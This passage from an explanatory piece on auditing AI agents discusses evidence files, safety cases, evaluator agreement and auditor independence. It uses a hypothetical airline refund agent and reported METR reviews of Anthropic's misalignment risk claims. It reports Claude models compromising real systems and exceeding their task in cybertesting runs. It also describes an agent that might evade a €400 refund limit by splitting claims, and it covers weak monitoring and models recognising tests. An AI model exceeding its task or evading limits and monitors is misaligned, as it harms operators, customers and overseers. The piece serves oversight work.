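Preparing for an audit can also expose gaps. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests, which had found three cases of Claude compromising real systems, missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

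### What an auditor can see

The claims an auditor can support depend on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | A claim about the refund agent that it can support | A claim that it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The agent got 12 of these 300 requests wrong | Customers get the same version that answered the auditor |
| Logs and settings as well | The version in service is the one the airline tested, and the airline counted every run | Nothing important happened outside the logs |
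| Staff and internal records as well | The airline's public claims match its private evidence | Nobody withheld anything |

An auditor who sees only outputs can show that a fault exists but not that there are none. METR (2026) had little more than outputs when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model through the API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. The tests therefore couldn't set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic.

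Logs and settings let an auditor check that safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A record of which filters ran on each chat would have revealed the gap, unlike tests of the public product. An auditor without such records can ask the developer. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that their results weren't misleading, although they had to take OpenAI's word that the answers were true.

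Access to staff and internal records lets an auditor compare what a company tells the public with what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic stated in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Records can also contain simple mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

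Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A level describes the thoroughness of the audit, not whether the agent passed.

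Most agent developers publish too little for outsiders to check even basic claims. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so the airline would have to ask for them in its contract.

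### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the company's models as of 15 July. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In February the company had rated this risk "very low". The August argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

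Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not change the conclusions.

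Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A finding of low risk is much weaker evidence if the assessors would probably have reached the same conclusion when the risk was high. Suppose they conclude "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high (invented figures). A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after learning of their conclusion.

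The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Anthropic had acknowledged some of these weaknesses in its own report, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believed, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Five days before the review appeared, the company announced better access for future reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto this team's conclusions. It can still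 require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An audit should therefore judge separately whether a claim is true and whether the developer's evidence establishes it. METR did this for the February report as well. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also used evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

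### Conclusions that rest on limited capability

If an agent is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, a more capable version needs a new safety argument, even if the developer hasn't weakened any safeguard. Suppose the old refund agent never got around its €400 limit because it never worked out how. A version that is better at solving problems might find a way, and the old version's clean record would be no evidence against this.

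Such conclusions may also expire faster than they used to. Most of the METR team that studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. A conclusion about limited capability that used to last six months would now last about three, or between two and four and a half over that range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure, which also makes it harder to tell when a conclusion has expired.

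A developer can state in advance which later versions a conclusion covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. The airline could define a similar scope by testing each version on 40 puzzles that require the agent to find a way around an obstacle in a simulated payment system. If the old version solves 3 and a new one solves 15, the conclusion that the agent can't get around its limit no longer applies, even if the new version has never tried to do so with a customer.

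Auditing a company for a fixed period, instead of one model at a time, can cover agents the public never sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. But the verdict applies to those weeks, so the airline would need a rule for handling later changes to the agent.

### One branch of a safety case

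A safety case can provide this rule because it links each claim to the evidence for it. When something changes, the airline can see which claims have lost their support. Engineers often diagram these links in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes that makers of automated vehicles develop the safety argument together with the vehicle and keep revising it after release. It cites a warning that engineers who gather evidence before writing the argument tend to build it around whatever evidence they already have. The paper gives a worked example but no trial in practice, so the cost of keeping such an argument current is still unclear.

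Suppose the airline says that the agent never pays more than €400 on one claim without an employee's approval. The refund tool now applies this limit to the total paid on each booking, but the agent could still split a large claim across two of the customer's bookings.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from 1 September (invented) | Changes that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool rejects any payment that takes a booking's total above €400 | 500 automated payment tests, all passed | The refund tool or the booking system |
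| The agent has no other way to send money | The list of permissions, and a search for workarounds that found none | Permissions, tools or the model |
| The agent doesn't charge part of a claim to another booking | 299 runs with claims above €400, with no such payment | The model, instructions or scaffold |
| The monitor catches most such payments if they happen | 45 of 50 known cases caught | Any part of the agent, or the monitor |

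In November the model's maker replaces the model. The first claim still holds because the tool applies the limit whatever the model requests. The list of permissions behind the second claim is unchanged, but the airline has to repeat the search because the new model may find a route that the old one missed. The 299 runs showed with 95% confidence that the old agent split fewer than 1% of such claims, but they provide little evidence about the new one. The airline also has to test the monitor on violations by the new version.

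The evidence for the third claim therefore expires at the first change to the model, instructions or scaffold, or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first. The fixed date is necessary because the agent's memory gains notes every week, and no single note is a clear reason to gather the evidence again.

The airline could make this branch last longer by adding a rule to the refund tool that allows payment only for the booking named in the customer's refund claim. The third claim would then depend on ordinary code instead of on what the agent happens not to do. The rule would be useless if the agent could change which booking the refund claim names.

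### The evidence file

The safety case shows which evidence supports each claim, but a second evaluator also needs the evidence itself. The airline can collect it in a file for each release.

| Item | What the file contains | What a second evaluator couldn't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The full record for both versions | Tell whether a different result comes from a different agent |
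| Tasks | All the requests and correct answers, or a sealed sample | Rerun the test |
| Runs | Transcripts and final booking states, including failed and crashed runs | See whether the airline left out bad results |
| Grader | Written rules, and any AI grader's model and instructions | Regrade the runs |
| Analysis plan | Formulas, weights and reasons for excluding a run, dated before the test | Tell a planned analysis from one chosen afterwards |
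| Decision rule | The conditions for release | Reach a verdict by the same standard |
| Known exceptions | Each condition that someone waived, with the name and reason | Judge whether the waiver was reasonable |

Leaving out failed runs can change the verdict. Suppose 20 of 300 runs crash and the agent gets 268 of the remaining 280 right. The airline could report a success rate of 95.7%, but customers whose requests crashed received no decision, and counting the crashes as failures gives 89.3%. If the file contains every run, the second evaluator can calculate both figures and check which one the analysis plan called for.

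Publishing the whole file would let anyone check it, but the tasks could then lose their value as a test. Keeping them secret avoids this but requires readers to trust the airline. A sealed sample is a compromise. The auditor draws 100 tasks in the same way as the airline's 300, keeps them private and publishes a checksum of the sample file before the test. When the auditor later releases the tasks, anyone can confirm that they are the original ones. If the agent gets 96% of the airline's tasks right but only 88% of the sealed ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the engineers have probably fitted the agent to the known tasks. After the release, the auditor needs a new sample for the next update and must work out 100 more answers from the fare rules.

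The same conflict is harder to resolve when the evidence includes a company's research secrets. METR could share its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Both positions are reasonable, but outsiders still can't reproduce METR's conclusions.

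A second auditor with the same access could check such a verdict without publishing the evidence. But each additional auditor is another possible target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is also a reason for the airline to remove passengers' names and medical details before it hands over transcripts.

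### Measuring agreement between evaluators

Two evaluators can disagree because of arithmetic, grading, chance or the decision rule, and the evidence file lets them check each separately. They begin by recalculating the scores from the recorded grades. The results should match exactly, and any difference means someone made a mistake or the analysis plan is unclear.

They then grade the same transcripts without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose the supervisor and an auditor each grade 300 runs (invented figures).

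| | Auditor: right | Auditor: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: right | 277 | 8 | 285 |
| Supervisor: wrong | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

The supervisor and the auditor agree on 96.7% of the runs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.7. But of the 23 runs that at least one of them marked as wrong, both marked only 13. The supervisor finds a success rate of 95% and the auditor 93%, so they reach opposite verdicts if the airline requires at least 94%.

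The two evaluators should read the ten disputed runs together. If most of them involve refunds paid as vouchers, the grading rules probably don't make clear whether a voucher counts. The airline can settle this in writing, and the evaluators can then both grade a fresh sample. Discussing the original ten until they agree would raise the kappa without showing that a third person would understand the rules.

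Next, the auditor runs the agent again on the same 300 tasks. If 6% of the tasks usually flip between right and wrong when nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference between the two evaluators' scores is √18/300, or 1.4 percentage points. A gap of up to about 3 points could therefore be due to chance. A gap of 6 points would suggest that the evaluators ran different configurations, or that their test environments differed in a way the file doesn't record.

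Finally, each evaluator applies the decision rule. One matching verdict is weak evidence that the rule is clear, because the evaluators could agree by chance. The airline can test the rule better by giving both evaluators the files from a dozen past updates, along with a few deliberately damaged versions.

People who read the same material can also agree on one conclusion and disagree on another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a threshold is meant to trigger action, this disagreement may matter more in practice than the agreement about risk.

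When a developer and an outsider each publish an explanation of the same events, readers can compare the two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the AISI cybersecurity tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. The company published the assessment alongside an independent report.

### Independence and payment

Agreement between evaluators is less convincing if both depend on the company they are assessing. Under Anthropic's stated standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.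 Gyges adds that accountants with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

People also move between the two organizations. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR. A former member of Anthropic's safety team may know where its tests are weak, but may also share its assumptions or hesitate to criticize friends. Barring all such people would leave few auditors who understand the systems.

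METR's October review shows that a critical audit can be published even when the company has a veto. But this is limited evidence of independence, because the public sees only the reviews a company allows. The new terms remove the veto, which is an improvement. They don't address Gyges's point about authority, because an auditor who can publish a warning still can't stop a release.

The fee is the most obvious pressure on the refund agent's auditor. If the airline chooses and pays the auditor for each update, an auditor who rejects three updates in a row may lose the contract. The airline could instead agree to a fixed fee for three years, payable whatever the verdict, and give up any right to veto the report. A group of airlines could also pay into a common fund whose administrator assigns auditors at random, though they would first have to agree on the administrator. In each case, the auditor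 should disclose who paid, who chose the tasks and what the airline refused to show.
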